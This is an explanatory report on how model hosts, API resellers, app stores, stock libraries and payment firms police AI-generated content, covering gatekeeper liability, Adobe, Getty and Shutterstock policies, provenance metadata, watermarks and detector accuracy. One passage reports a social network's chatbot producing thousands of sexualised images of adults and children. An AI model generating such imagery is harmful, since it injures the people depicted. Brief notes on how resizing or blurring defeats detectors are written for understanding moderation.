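# How Stock Libraries, App Stores, API Resellers and Model Hosts Enforce Rules on AI-Generated Content

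## What counts as an intermediary, and what can each one control?

AI-generated content is text, imagery, sound or video that a computer model produces on request. The organisation that trained the model is its developer. Other companies usually stand between the developer and the public, such as the stock library that sells a generated picture, the app store that carries an image-making app, or the site from which people download the model itself. These intermediaries store, sell, run or distribute AI models, AI apps or AI-made content that others made. The term describes a role, so one company can be both a developer and an intermediary. Google, for example, trains image models and also runs an app store that distributes other people's apps.

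Lawyers tend to use "intermediary" more narrowly. EU law treats a company as a hosting service when it stores information that a user has provided and asked it to store. A generated picture fits that definition badly because the user asked for it but didn't provide it, a problem that *Between Search and Platform* (2026) examines for ChatGPT. Most scholars go further, according to *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (2024), and hold that companies offering generative models are not platforms and should not have platforms' legal defences. The wide sense is more useful for asking who could stop a fake image, because it includes companies that run somebody else's model as well as those that only store the model.

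### One picture, from model to reader

Suppose someone reading the news sees a photograph of a town's mayor accepting an envelope of cash, which never happened. The picture's history could be as follows.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine its output) anyone can download, run and alter. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) contrasts such models with closed ones, which people can reach only through a website or programming interface that the developer controls. A developer can filter every request to a closed model but can't see how an open-weight model is used once it is on someone else's computer.

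The model has probably never learned what this mayor looks like, so a hobbyist makes a LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a small add-on file that adapts an existing model, for example to reproduce one person's face. Full retraining can change every parameter, whereas LoRA freezes them all, trains two thin matrices for each layer it adapts, and adds their product to that layer's weights. For a layer with 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank 8 adapter needs 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so the file is small and training takes little computing. Hawkins and colleagues found uploaders who reported using as few as 20 photographs.

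The hobbyist uploads the LoRA to a model host, a site where people share models for others to download. Hugging Face, the best known, held more than 300,000 model repositories in August 2023, according to Gorwa and Veale's *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), and over 1.2 million by the time of Hawkins and colleagues' study. Some hosts also run models for visitors. Hugging Face has demo pages, called Spaces, where a visitor can run a model in the browser.

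The next company in the chain is an API reseller, which sells access to other firms' models through its own programming interface. A customer's software sends a prompt and gets a picture back. If a model's developer has set usage rules, the reseller's contract may include pass-through terms, which are clauses that bind its customers to those rules. One customer builds a photo app, which an app store reviews and offers to phone users. One of those users makes the picture of the mayor and submits it to a stock library. The library licenses it to a news site, where the reader sees it. Payment companies handle the money at several of these steps.

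Each company on the route saw only part of what happened. The host had a file with the mayor's name on it but never saw the picture, which the stock library received without knowing about the file. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), knowledge is generally split in AI supply chains, with users understanding best what they want the system for, developers and others further up the chain knowing more about how it fails, and nobody knowing everything. Developers can see more when the chain is built on closed models. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes firms that use their own legal data to adapt OpenAI's models into assistants for lawyers, with OpenAI supplying both the model and the computing for the adaptation.

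Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) can take a much shorter path. The term means sexual or nude images of a real person, genuine or synthetic, made or shared without that person's consent. A nudify app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude image, so its user needs neither a LoRA nor a stock library. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) draws on more than a hundred sources to map the technologies behind AI-made NCII. It identifies 11 kinds, including app stores, developer platforms, payment processors, search engines, advertising platforms and cloud services, but not stock libraries. Ding and colleagues also point out that nudify apps do not disclose which model they run, and they knew of no study that had traced it. An app store that removes a nudify app will therefore struggle to notify the developer of the model behind it.

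People also make synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery with open models on their own machines, as *It Takes a Forum* (2026) notes. In that case, the model host may be the last company able to intervene before the image is made.

### What each company can see and do

The table shows what each company can observe given the ordinary design of its service, but not whether anyone at the company looks.

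| Intermediary | Model files | Prompts | Outputs | Account identity | Payments | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model host, download only | Yes, with name, tags and description | No | Only sample images on the page | Uploader; downloader if sign-in is required | Tips or fees, where offered | Refuse, label, restrict access, delist, ban the uploader |
| Model host that runs the model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Uploader; visitor if signed in | Computing fees | All of the above, plus block a prompt or switch off the demo |
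| API reseller | If it runs the model itself | Yes | Yes | Business customer, seldom the end user | Yes | Refuse prompts, filter or label outputs, cut off a customer |
| App maker | Seldom | Yes | Yes | App user | Often through the store | Refuse, label, close accounts |
| App store | No | No | Only what reviewers see in testing | App maker and downloader | Purchases through the store | Refuse, restrict by age, delist |
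| Stock library | No | Only if the contributor discloses them | Yes | Contributor and buyer | Yes | Refuse, label, restrict the licence, delist |
| Payment company | No | No | Only what the seller shows publicly | Seller and payer | Yes | Refuse a seller, set conditions, cut off |
| Cloud, domain or sign-on provider | May store them unread | Seldom | Seldom | Its business customer | Its own fees | Suspend or cut off |

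Intermediaries differ most sharply in whether they store a model or run it. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), an analysis under German law, explains that someone who publishes a model only as a download cannot keep the prompts or the pictures, because both exist only on the user's computer. The same company can do both. Hugging Face cannot see what people do with a downloaded file, but it could in principle inspect every request to a Space.

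Companies at the bottom of the table have the reverse problem, because they have a lot of power but can see very little. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 85 nudify websites by the trust-and-safety publication Indicator. Amazon and Cloudflare supplied hosting or content delivery to 62 of them, and Google's sign-on service worked on 53. Any of these firms could affect dozens of sites with a single decision. In May 2025, a sexual deepfake site with more than 650,000 users closed after one critical supplier ended its service. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue for giving cloud companies legal duties over the most powerful AI systems, including record-keeping and verification, but warn that a wider role puts customers' confidentiality at risk.

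An intermediary can control one access point to a model without controlling the model itself. In late December 2025, a chatbot attached to a large social network produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children. The network restricted the chatbot to paying subscribers on 9 January 2026, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model by other routes. Ding and colleagues conclude that closing one of a model's interfaces leaves the others open.

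### Before publication and after a complaint

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) defines content moderation as a platform's decision whether to publish, remove or flag what users submit. An intermediary can make that decision before anyone sees the item. A stock library can reject a file, an app store can turn down an app, and a reseller can block a prompt or attach provenance metadata, which is signed information in a file that records how it was made. An intermediary can also wait until somebody objects. The formal version of this is notice and takedown, in which a platform must remove material after a valid complaint.

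Early American internet cases show why a company might prefer to wait rather than screen content. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) recounts two defamation suits against online services. In 1991 a court treated CompuServe like a bookseller, which is liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it carried. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy like a newspaper, which has far more responsibility for its content, because Prodigy advertised itself as family-friendly and screened messages. The second court accepted that its ruling might lead Prodigy to screen less. Congress overrode the ruling in 1996, but the same incentive returns whenever the law holds companies that screen to a stricter standard.

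Checking an upload also costs money. In an economic model on The Laboratorium (2023), a law blog, the platform knows only the probability that each item is harmful. It can take the item down, leave it up, or pay to find out. For the mayor's LoRA, finding out might mean asking the uploader for proof of consent or running the file to see what it produces. A host that receives thousands of uploads will do this for few of them and guess from names and tags for the rest.

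A reseller that cuts off a customer blocks their next request, but a host that deletes a LoRA cannot disable the copies people have already downloaded. On one large model-sharing site, Hawkins and colleagues counted 34,439 models that uploaders had marked as depicting well-known people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The download count overstates the number of users, since one person may download many files. Of about 2,000 such models examined more closely across two hosts, 96% depicted women.

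### When should a third party have to prevent wrongdoing?

The standard theory comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, wrote about accountants, lawyers and employers. The article's subject is liability for private parties who did not commit the misconduct but could disrupt it by withholding their cooperation. An accountant who refuses to sign the books stops the fraud. Zittrain, who carried the theory over to the internet, quotes the four conditions under which Kraakman thought the law should compel such refusals:

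- Practicable penalties on the wrongdoers cannot deter serious misconduct. For an AI intermediary this confines the duty to grave harms whose makers the courts cannot effectively reach, so NCII from anonymous accounts qualifies far more easily than an unlabelled picture of a sunset.
- Private incentives to keep the gate are missing or inadequate. The law should ask whether the company would do the job anyway, as a stock library might to keep its buyers' trust, or whether it profits from the traffic it ought to stop.
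- The gatekeeper can and will prevent misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could go. An AI intermediary must therefore control something that its users cannot simply get from a competitor.
- Legal rules can induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. The company must be able to tell a forbidden file, prompt or picture from a permitted one without checking everything by hand.

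The reliability condition is the hardest for AI intermediaries to meet. Open-weight files are easy to copy and there are many hosts, so activity banned by one service can easily move to another, which is called displacement. Payment companies and cloud providers seem better able to meet this condition because sellers have fewer substitutes for them, but their detection costs seem higher because they see so little of what they would have to judge.

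Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent third parties, and distinguished several gatekeeper roles. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone watches and steers a client over a long relationship. An app store or a payment company can be a bouncer, but only a company that sees individual requests, such as a reseller or a host running the model, is in a position to be a chaperone.

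Objections to the theory predate AI. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, observes that gatekeepers may put more effort into escaping liability than into preventing wrongdoing, and that they depend financially on the clients they must monitor, as an app store does when it takes a share of an app's sales. *Multiple Gatekeepers* examines cases like the mayor's picture, where several gatekeepers serve one client and each one's power to deter depends on what the others do. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that Kraakman's definition treats the people at the gate only as possible wrongdoers, when they also have rights to speech and privacy. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, opposed liability most strongly. CDT (2012) argued that users should answer for their unlawful acts and that intermediaries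 generally should not, because protecting intermediaries leaves more room for expression and new services. MacCarthy (2010), in *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability*, reports the opposing economic case that intermediaries can bear the burden at the lowest cost, because they can find wrongdoers online more easily than governments can.

### Content or tool?

Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both a store of content and an open-ended tool, and that rules written for posts and pictures therefore fit it badly. Kraakman's gatekeepers, by contrast, knew what kind of thing they were letting through.

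A model holds content because it can reproduce what it learned. GPT-J, an open language model, memorised at least 1% of its training data, and anyone who prompts it well can recover passages. Gorwa and Veale reason that if illegal material comes out that easily, the model resembles a compressed file, and compressing an illegal file does not make it lawful. Cases are harder when a model reconstructs something that was never in the data in that form, such as a living artist's style or a biography assembled from scattered facts. Hosts cannot screen for this by reading the training data. They often have no access to it, and even when they do, the problem may appear only once the model has combined many harmless pieces.

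British law on child abuse imagery already covers data that someone could convert into an illegal picture, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that a generative model could fit that wording in some conditions. They leave open whether a model becomes legally equivalent to an intimate image as soon as it can produce that image, or only when somebody publishes the model with a suitable prompt.

A model is also a tool, and one file serves purposes that its maker never considered. A moderator could judge it by its intended use, which the title and description often reveal; by its realised use, meaning misuse the host has learned of; or by its potential use, meaning what people might do with the model's abilities. Gorwa and Veale compare the three to intent, knowledge and strict liability in law. Intended use is the easiest to assess, but also the easiest for an uploader to disguise. Realised use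 requires monitoring the outside world, and potential use, the most demanding basis, requires foresight that few hosts have.

The dilemma seems most severe for general models. A LoRA that reproduces one private person's face has far fewer uses, and a moderator can ask whether that person consented without predicting how the model will be used. Even so, hosts have written rules that cover images but not the models that make them. Hawkins and colleagues found that in late 2024 one large host's policy banned suggestive images of real people on its pages but did not clearly ban models that could make them, so a model with innocuous sample pictures could stay. The site banned models of real people's likenesses the following spring.

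## How do stock libraries decide which AI images to sell?

A stock library licenses ready-made photographs, illustrations and video to advertisers, publishers and designers. Contributors supply the files, keep the copyright and earn a royalty on each sale. At Getty Images, the royalty is between 15% and 45%. Buyers pay for the picture and for some assurance that nobody will sue them for using it. Libraries therefore ask contributors to show that they own their work and that the people in it agreed to appear.

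That assurance is harder to give for an AI image, because the library seldom knows whose work the model was trained on. Adobe Stock accepts AI images on the contributor's word. Getty Images, which also owns iStock, and Shutterstock refuse AI images from contributors, although both sell AI image generators to their own customers. The three are still competitors because Getty called off a $3.7 billion merger with Shutterstock after a regulatory hurdle in Britain, according to Ray (2026), in *Getty Images Pulls Plug on $3.7 Billion Shutterstock Merger*.

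### Getty's ban, and a mistaken report about Shutterstock

Getty stopped accepting AI images in September 2022 because of copyright concerns, Gizmodo Australia (2022) reported. A year later, Adobe built its own image model, Firefly, into Photoshop and its other Creative Cloud programs, and Getty emailed contributors that the ban covered those tools too. PetaPixel's *Getty Specifically Calls Out Adobe Firefly in Its Latest Rejection of AI* interpreted the email as covering even Generative Fill and Generative Expand, which alter or extend an existing photograph.

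Getty Images' current rule is much the same. It asks for original work "not created or modified with generative AI" and lists Stable Diffusion, DALL-E, Midjourney and Firefly as examples of excluded tools. It accepts limited retouching, including with AI tools, so contributors have to judge where retouching becomes generative modification. Applicants upload six non-AI samples for review. For news pictures, Getty Images bans AI post-production tools, except for conventional retouching of staged portraits that doesn't change the facts of the scene.

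Shutterstock's rules bar contributors from submitting AI images, as contributors in 2026 tell one another. The same PetaPixel article contrasted Getty with Shutterstock and said Shutterstock allowed such submissions, but that was already wrong when the article came out.

Shutterstock announced its plan for AI-generated content on 25 October 2022, together with an expanded partnership with OpenAI. *Is AI Art Another Industrial Revolution in the Making?* (January 2023) records that the company announced a ban on uploads from other AI generators at the same time. On 30 March 2023, a contributor called RALPH_L posted the text of a rejection notice on Adobe's user forum, which stated that ownership of AI content "cannot be assigned to an individual". The same words appear in Shutterstock's *Content Policy Updates*, the help page that sets out its current refusal. Shutterstock gave the same answer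 in a contributor FAQ last updated in April 2024. The rule has therefore been in place since October 2022.

The mistake probably arose because Shutterstock does sell AI images. When a customer makes an image with Shutterstock's generator and downloads it, Shutterstock adds it to its collection for other customers to license. Anyone browsing the library could reasonably assume that contributors had uploaded these images. Pond5, a media marketplace that Shutterstock owns, writes that it "can no longer accept" AI content, which suggests that it once did.

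### An Adobe Stock submission, step by step

The steps below follow Adobe Stock's rules as of their June 2026 update. Suppose a contributor has used Midjourney to make a photorealistic picture of a baker behind a shop counter.

**Rights in the tool's output.** The contributor must check that Midjourney's terms allow commercial sale through a stock library. Adobe gives no guidance on other companies' licences. By submitting the picture, the contributor warrants that they hold all the necessary rights and that the picture doesn't infringe anyone else's. If either statement is false, the contributor has broken the agreement.

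Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines* apply the same bans to the prompt, title and keywords. Contributors may not name a real person, artist, fictional character or government agency, or refer to copyrighted works or other intellectual property that belongs to someone else. Adobe also bans wording that presents the image as a real news event.

A contributor may imitate an artist's style only after verifying that the artist's work is out of copyright and that no other rights apply, such as publicity or cultural heritage rights. Adobe's *Submit generative AI content* does not list submitting the prompt as a step. A reviewer can read the title and keywords but can only guess at the prompt from the picture.

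Adobe requires the contributor to tick "Created using generative AI tools" for every AI-generated file. The baker in the picture looks like a person but isn't a real one, so the contributor also ticks "People and Property are fictional". A picture of an empty beach would need only the first tick. The title must describe the subject without using the words "generative AI", so the buyer has to learn the picture's origin from the label.

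Edited photographs also need the label if AI changed, augmented or added a primary subject. According to Adobe, adding a person, animal or object requires the label, as does recolouring the main subject, but extending the background or removing an unwanted stranger does not. A photograph with a partly generated background can therefore count as an ordinary photograph.

A model release is a signed consent from the person shown, and a property release is the equivalent for recognisable buildings or objects. Adobe requires a model release if a contributor uploads a photograph of a real person, such as a baker, as a prompt or types that person's name. If the picture wasn't based on a real person, the contributor ticks a box saying the people are fictional instead of supplying a model release.

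A model can also produce a real person's face without anyone asking for it. In the forum thread *Massive spike in "Illustrative Editorial" & "Similar Content" rejections?* (2026), a contributor described an AI video on a stock platform, later identified as Adobe Stock, in which Jesus had exactly the face of a famous film actor. The contributor thought both the uploader and the reviewers had missed it. An uploader who misses a likeness like this ticks the box without knowing whether what they are certifying is true.

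**File type and quality.** Contributors submit an AI image of a baker as a photo if it looks as if a camera took it, while they would submit an image of a dragon as an illustration. Adobe's *Generative AI photo submission guidelines* rule out incorrect anatomy, inconsistent lighting and embedded text.

**Editorial use.** Libraries license some files only for illustrating articles, often because they show brands or products that nobody has cleared for advertising. Adobe accepts no AI-generated content in its collection of this kind, Illustrative Editorial, because images there must be authentic, unmodified depictions of real subjects. The rule limits where contributors may submit AI images, but it does little to control how a magazine uses one licensed from the main collection.

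**Near-duplicates and volume.** Adobe allows at most three iterations of similar files. It treats excessive submissions as spam and may block or close an account for them. Adobe's *Submit distinct content* counts files as similar if they show the same subject from slightly different angles, repeat an idea with a new colour or filter, or show different pictures under identical titles and keywords. Adobe also sets a weekly limit that varies by contributor. The picture of the baker then enters a moderation queue, and Adobe gives a reason if it refuses the picture.

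The fake picture of the mayor would break several of these rules, since it names a real person, implies a newsworthy event and has no release. A contributor who wanted to sell it anyway would leave the AI box unchecked and describe the mayor as a businessman, and Adobe's reviewers would have to notice that the declaration and description were false.

### Why refuse uploads and sell a generator?

Shutterstock gives two reasons for refusing AI images from contributors. Contributors must prove that they own what they submit, and Shutterstock holds that no individual can own an AI image because the model draws on many artists' work. It also wants to pay the artists whose work trained the model, which it can't do when it doesn't know which model made a file.

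The ownership reason is the weaker of the two. Shutterstock's own generator also learned from many artists, and Shutterstock licenses its output to customers who did not make it. If no individual can own such an image, the same doubt applies to those sales. The payment reason does distinguish Shutterstock's generator from the tools contributors use. OpenAI and LG, whose technology Shutterstock used for its generator, trained on data licensed from Shutterstock, so Shutterstock knows whose work was used and can pay those artists from its Contributor Fund. The fund made its first payments from these data deals in the last quarter of 2022, and PetaPixel put the total at over $4 million in 2023. Smaller libraries reason similarly. Depositphotos refuses contributors' AI files because the tools and datasets behind them are difficult to verify, but it sells images from its own tools, which it runs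 with Bria.ai.

Knowing the model's origins also lets a library offer an indemnity, a promise to cover the buyer, often up to a fixed sum, if someone brings a legal claim over the picture. The sums are part of the sales pitch:

- Getty Images' *Modify any creative image to make it your own with AI* offers automatic protection of up to $50,000 for each generated image, with no cap for enterprise customers.
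- iStock offers $10,000 per image on a plan costing $14.99 a month, and advertises a model trained exclusively on licensed content.
- Shutterstock includes protection against claims about AI training in all its licences for AI-generated content.

A library that gave the same promise for a stranger's Midjourney picture would be insuring a training set that it had never seen.

 

A contributor who replied to RALPH_L in 2023 gave a simpler explanation, that Shutterstock refuses AI uploads because it sells AI generation itself and does not want the competition. The company's stated reasons don't rule this out, and either motive would lead to the same policy.

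Getty keeps its two businesses further apart than Shutterstock does. It does not add generated images to its libraries for others to license, so it can market those libraries as the work of people. Its lawsuit against Stability AI gives it another reason for caution. Gould (2026) recounts in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that the suit accused Stability AI of training Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Selling Stable Diffusion images would have been hard to reconcile with that claim. Getty is still willing to work with AI companies, and signed a display agreement with OpenAI in June 2026.

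*“Always AI-free” says iStock* (Juniper, 2026) points out that iStock promises buyers that people made every image in its library, but then encourages them to change those images with AI. A contributor who replaces part of a photograph with Firefly breaks Getty's rules, while a buyer can alter the same photograph with a tool that Getty sells. Getty can defend the distinction because the buyer knows that AI changed the picture, but the people who eventually see it may not.

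Adobe's position is different because it makes the AI tools and also runs the library. Adobe argues in its *Generative AI FAQ* that useful, clearly labelled AI work belongs in its marketplace, and it pays the same royalties for that work as for any other. It trains Firefly on Stock content and pays a bonus to eligible contributors whose files it used. The 2024 bonus depended on how many of a contributor's files Adobe had approved and how many licences those files had sold (Adobe, 2024). PetaPixel's *Adobe Brings Even More Generative AI to Adobe Stock* (2024) describes how buyers can also use Firefly to replace a picture's background or expand its frame before they license it. Adobe can therefore earn from customers who want a photograph, an AI image or a photograph edited with AI.

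Neither policy has protected the traditional stock business. Bauernschmitt (2026), *Image Market*, surveyed 534 photographers, agency staff and picture buyers in Germany in January and February 2026. It found that 65.2% of buyers in advertising and public relations expected to buy less archive material because of AI, as did 40.4% of those in journalism. Adobe's president, David Wadhwani, told investors that the company's traditional stock business had suffered "a steeper decline than we expected" in the first quarter of its 2026 financial year, according to a forum post by Pieter12. Getty filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. A Reuters report, quoted in Slashdot's *Getty Images Files For US Bankruptcy, Advances Restructuring Plan* (2026), cited both heavy debt and growing competition from AI imagery, so it is impossible to tell how much of Getty's trouble came from AI.

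### How much of each library is AI-made?

The best figures come from people who record the totals shown on the libraries' own search pages. Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, has tracked Adobe Stock this way for years, and PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reported the results. Bauernschmitt recorded totals from several libraries within ten minutes of each other on 9 March 2026.

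| Library | Date | Total | Marked as AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adobe Stock | May 2023 | About 340 million | 8.5 million | 2.5% |
| Adobe Stock | April 2025 | 655 million | 313 million | 48% |
| Adobe Stock | 9 March 2026 | 894.4 million | 432.5 million | 48% |
| Shutterstock | 9 March 2026 | 542.9 million | 9.1 million | 1.7% |
| Getty Images | 9 March 2026 | 273.3 million | Refuses AI images | None by policy |

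Adobe disputed the 2025 percentage in a statement to PetaPixel, which quoted no alternative figure. Shutterstock's 9.1 million are presumably mostly pictures that customers made with its generator, since it refuses AI-generated files from contributors.

These counts include only files marked as AI, so an AI image whose contributor left the box empty counts as non-AI. Adobe's figures give some reason to suspect that this matters. Between the last two readings, the number of AI files grew by about 119 million and the number of non-AI files by about 120 million. Contributors had taken some twenty years to supply the first 342 million non-AI images, so it is hard to believe that they added another third in eleven months. The two counts may have covered different kinds of file, or undeclared AI work may have raised the non-AI count, but the totals alone are not enough to tell which.

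AI images are rare elsewhere. Twelve German agencies that reported their holdings to Bauernschmitt had 20.7 million pictures in total. Only 3,050 were AI-made, all held by two of the agencies. The sample is small and self-selected, but that can't explain so large a contrast with Adobe. Bauernschmitt describes a market in which one global company floods the supply with AI images while almost everyone else declines them.

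### Refusals, limits and closed accounts

In January and February 2025, Adobe accepted more than 29 million AI images a month, or about eleven every second, by Kneschke's count. Waiting times for publication grew from a few days to more than two months in some cases. Many photographers then reported a sharp rise in refusals, usually for similarity to content already in the collection. One wrote on Adobe's forum that their acceptance rate had fallen from 95% to 20% or less.

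Adobe (2025) announced weekly submission limits in May of that year. Contributors who reach their limit, or who have too many files awaiting review, must pause before uploading more. Kneschke reported that the limits depended on past acceptance rates, sales and other factors. Adobe did not tell contributors their individual limits. When one contributor asked, a forum volunteer replied that they would know their limit when they reached it.

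Newcomers objected most to the limits. The formula rewards sales and a long record, so it will slow them down. One complained that established contributors could still keep more than 2,000 files under review. Other contributors welcomed the limits. A vector artist called them a good response to "AI junk", and in February 2026 another contributor found them easier than before. Adobe responded publicly through PetaPixel, saying its policies help customers discover unique, high-impact work and reward originality.

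If the counts in the table are comparable, Adobe's AI collection grew by about 11 million files a month between April 2025 and March 2026, well below the pace of early 2025. This slowdown is consistent with the limits and refusals having worked, though Adobe may also have removed old files. Forum volunteers, who are experienced users rather than Adobe staff, believe it has and call these "audit removals".

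The similarity rule applies to photographers as well as to people who upload AI images. In October 2025, a new contributor reported 306 acceptances and about 200 refusals, mostly for similar content. A volunteer replied that the filter often made no sense and had refused unique images, and advised sending a few unrelated pictures a day. In April 2026, a contributor to the *Massive spike* thread asked whether Adobe was tightening the filter to cope with the size of its library after letting AI images flood it. Photographers who spent money on equipment and travel can fairly resent a limit that other people's mass uploads made necessary. But Adobe's buyers have the same problem with thousands of near-identical sunsets whether they are photographs or AI images.

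Some photographers want Adobe to go further. In *KI Bilder ohne Kennzeichnung* ("AI images without labelling", 2025), a German photographer complained that countless AI pictures appeared even with the filter set to exclude them. They predicted that real photographs would soon earn nothing, and said Adobe didn't care because it earns from every sale.

There is much less evidence about account closures. One contributor on Adobe Community, Adobe's user forum, reported losing an account in September 2025. Another post there was a complaint about a blocked account and an email that gave no specific reason. Both posts give only one side of the story, and neither shows whether AI images were the cause. Adobe's guidelines tell contributors to contact its support team if they think their account was closed in error.

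Libraries that refuse AI images have to recognise them first. Creative Bloq reported that, early in its ban, Getty relied on users to report offending pictures while it worked on a filter with the coalition behind the C2PA provenance standard. According to Shutterstock's *Why was my content rejected as Non-Licensable Content?*, the company classes files that appear to be AI-made as "non-licensable" and refuses them. Editors at Stocksy, a smaller library, look for signs of manipulation at full magnification and ask the contributor about anything suspicious. Stocksy admits that neither detection software nor human review is infallible. Traditional editing can leave the same traces as AI generation.

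MotionElements' *Policy on AI-generated content and contributor accounts* requires contributors who want to sell AI work to open a second account for it. This lets the company separate AI work from other submissions without judging each file from scratch, but it depends on contributors using the right account.

### One file, several libraries

Many contributors sell the same files through several libraries. Getty's non-exclusive agreement allows this, and a volunteer on Adobe's forum confirmed that Adobe claims no exclusive rights either. Bauernschmitt warns that adding up the libraries' totals therefore counts many pictures more than once. Nobody seems to have measured how many AI files are sold through more than one library.

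In *User with Adobe AI generated footage is cross selling to Shutterstock* (2026), a video maker who posts as jackthegiantkiller complained that a client had sent over poor-quality footage licensed from Shutterstock. Someone had made it with Adobe's Firefly, and a matching profile was selling it on Adobe Stock. Selling on both sites broke none of Adobe's rules, but Shutterstock's rules forbade the upload. The video maker reported the account to Shutterstock, and two weeks later another user found that its link no longer worked.

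That user also noticed that most of the seller's files on Adobe Stock had been hidden at first because the user's search settings excluded AI content. The seller had evidently declared the files as AI-made to Adobe, where doing so had little downside. Shutterstock would have refused them if it had known they were AI-made.

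## How reliable are the labels that intermediaries attach?

The seller who declared AI footage to Adobe but not to Shutterstock shows that a label is unreliable when it rests only on the uploader's word. Intermediaries can also read provenance metadata attached to the file, look for an invisible watermark in the picture or sound, or run software that tries to detect AI generation from the content alone.

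### Four ways to mark a file

Uploaders make declarations under a rule about what they must disclose. They tick a box, the service records the answer in its own database, and a label appears beside the file. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found labelling measures on 18 of 40 popular social platforms in spring 2025.

Even honest uploaders may leave AI-generated content undeclared, because the disclosure rules have gaps. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared four platforms in August 2026 and found that Instagram required creators to declare realistic AI video and audio but not still images, while X required nothing. Someone could post the fake photograph of the mayor on Instagram without breaking the disclosure rule. Other uploaders lie, or don't realise that an editing tool used AI. If the service stores a declaration only in its database, the declaration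 is also missing from any copy of the picture that somebody downloads.

Provenance metadata addresses that last problem. Under the C2PA standard, the camera, editing program or image generator attaches a manifest, a set of statements about where the file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. The software binds the manifest to the file cryptographically and signs it with a digital certificate. A platform that receives the file can check the signature, read the statement about AI and display a label. Leica sold the first consumer camera with this feature in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). The main weakness, according to the same source, is that credentials are optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most upload processes remove them. A platform can therefore treat a valid manifest as good evidence but can't conclude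 anything from a missing one.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026) points out that credentials support checks on a file's origin but do not establish that its content is accurate. An unedited flood photograph with a valid manifest is still misleading if its caption gives the wrong year.

An invisible watermark is part of the content itself, so losing the metadata doesn't affect it. Google's SynthID, for example, changes a picture in small ways that people can't see but a matching detector can recognise. When Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded AI files to social platforms and downloaded them again, most of the original signals were gone, but those that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools look for survived.

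Watermarks fail mainly because they are often missing. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes embedded signals as precise when present, but found only in content from generators whose makers cooperate. Rijsbosch and colleagues tried ten popular tools and found SynthID in the output of only three. Anyone running an open-weight model on their own computer can usually skip the watermarking step. Even when a watermark is present, a platform needs access to the right detector to read it. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for only six of thirteen companies, and fooled all but one of those detectors.

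Detection software has to work on images that carry no marks. Some detectors learn from large collections of real and generated images. Others look for traces of how generators work. Most image generators produce a compressed version of a picture, then use a component called a decoder to turn it into pixels. Compressing and decoding such a picture again barely changes it, but a real photograph changes more because it didn't come from the decoder.

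Pandey (2026) measured this effect in *Déjà VAE*, with the threshold set to flag 5% of real photographs by mistake. Given the generator's exact decoder, the method caught 94% to 100% of images from four versions of Stable Diffusion. With a nearly identical decoder, it caught only 7% to 42%. Pandey also trained detectors on the same trace, and they lost 19 to 27 percentage points after a single resize and re-save, or after a mild blur. Online services routinely resize and re-save pictures, so an uploader can defeat this kind of detector by accident.

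High scores on standard tests are weak evidence that a detector will work on real uploads. Pandey found that in one popular test set, every real photograph was 500 pixels wide, while only one of the 11,170 generated images was. A program that measured only the width would have scored almost perfectly.

*WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from images that had circulated online, many of them as evidence for claims about public events. It contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs. The ten specialised visual detectors caught 28% of the fakes on average and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. General-purpose AI models that accept images did better, catching 52% and wrongly flagging 6%. One correctly flagged a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, and its explanation cited the fact that the sign had survived the blaze.

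Detectors had particular trouble with small edits. Someone had removed two parked vehicles from one photograph in the collection and submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors classified the image as real. The collection favours fakes that someone had documented, so ordinary AI images may be easier or harder to catch. Still, *Fusion Under Component Failure* notes that detectors tend to classify unfamiliar images as real, so passing the check is poor evidence that a file is a photograph.

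### How many flags are wrong?

How far anyone should trust a detector's flags depends on both its accuracy and the share of uploads that are AI-made. Suppose a service receives one million uploads, 30% of them AI-made, and its detector is right 95% of the time on both AI-made and other uploads. It would correctly flag 285,000 uploads and wrongly flag 35,000, so about 89% of its flags would be correct.

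- It catches 95% of the 300,000 AI files, which is 285,000, and misses 15,000.
- It wrongly flags 5% of the 700,000 other files, which is 35,000.
- It therefore flags 320,000 files in total, and 11% of those flags are wrong.

If only 2% of the uploads are AI-made, the same detector catches 19,000 of the 20,000 AI files and wrongly flags 49,000 of the other 980,000, so 72% of its 68,000 flags are wrong.

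If a share *p* of uploads is AI-made, and a detector flags a share *r* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of flags that are wrong is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *rp*]. The table applies this formula to the illustrative detector and to two results from Yu and colleagues.

| Detector | AI files caught | Other files wrongly flagged | Wrong flags if 30% are AI | Wrong flags if 2% are AI |
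|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 95% | 5% | 11% | 72% |
| Average of ten visual detectors | 27.6% | 11.6% | 49% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60% | 1.6% | 6% | 56% |

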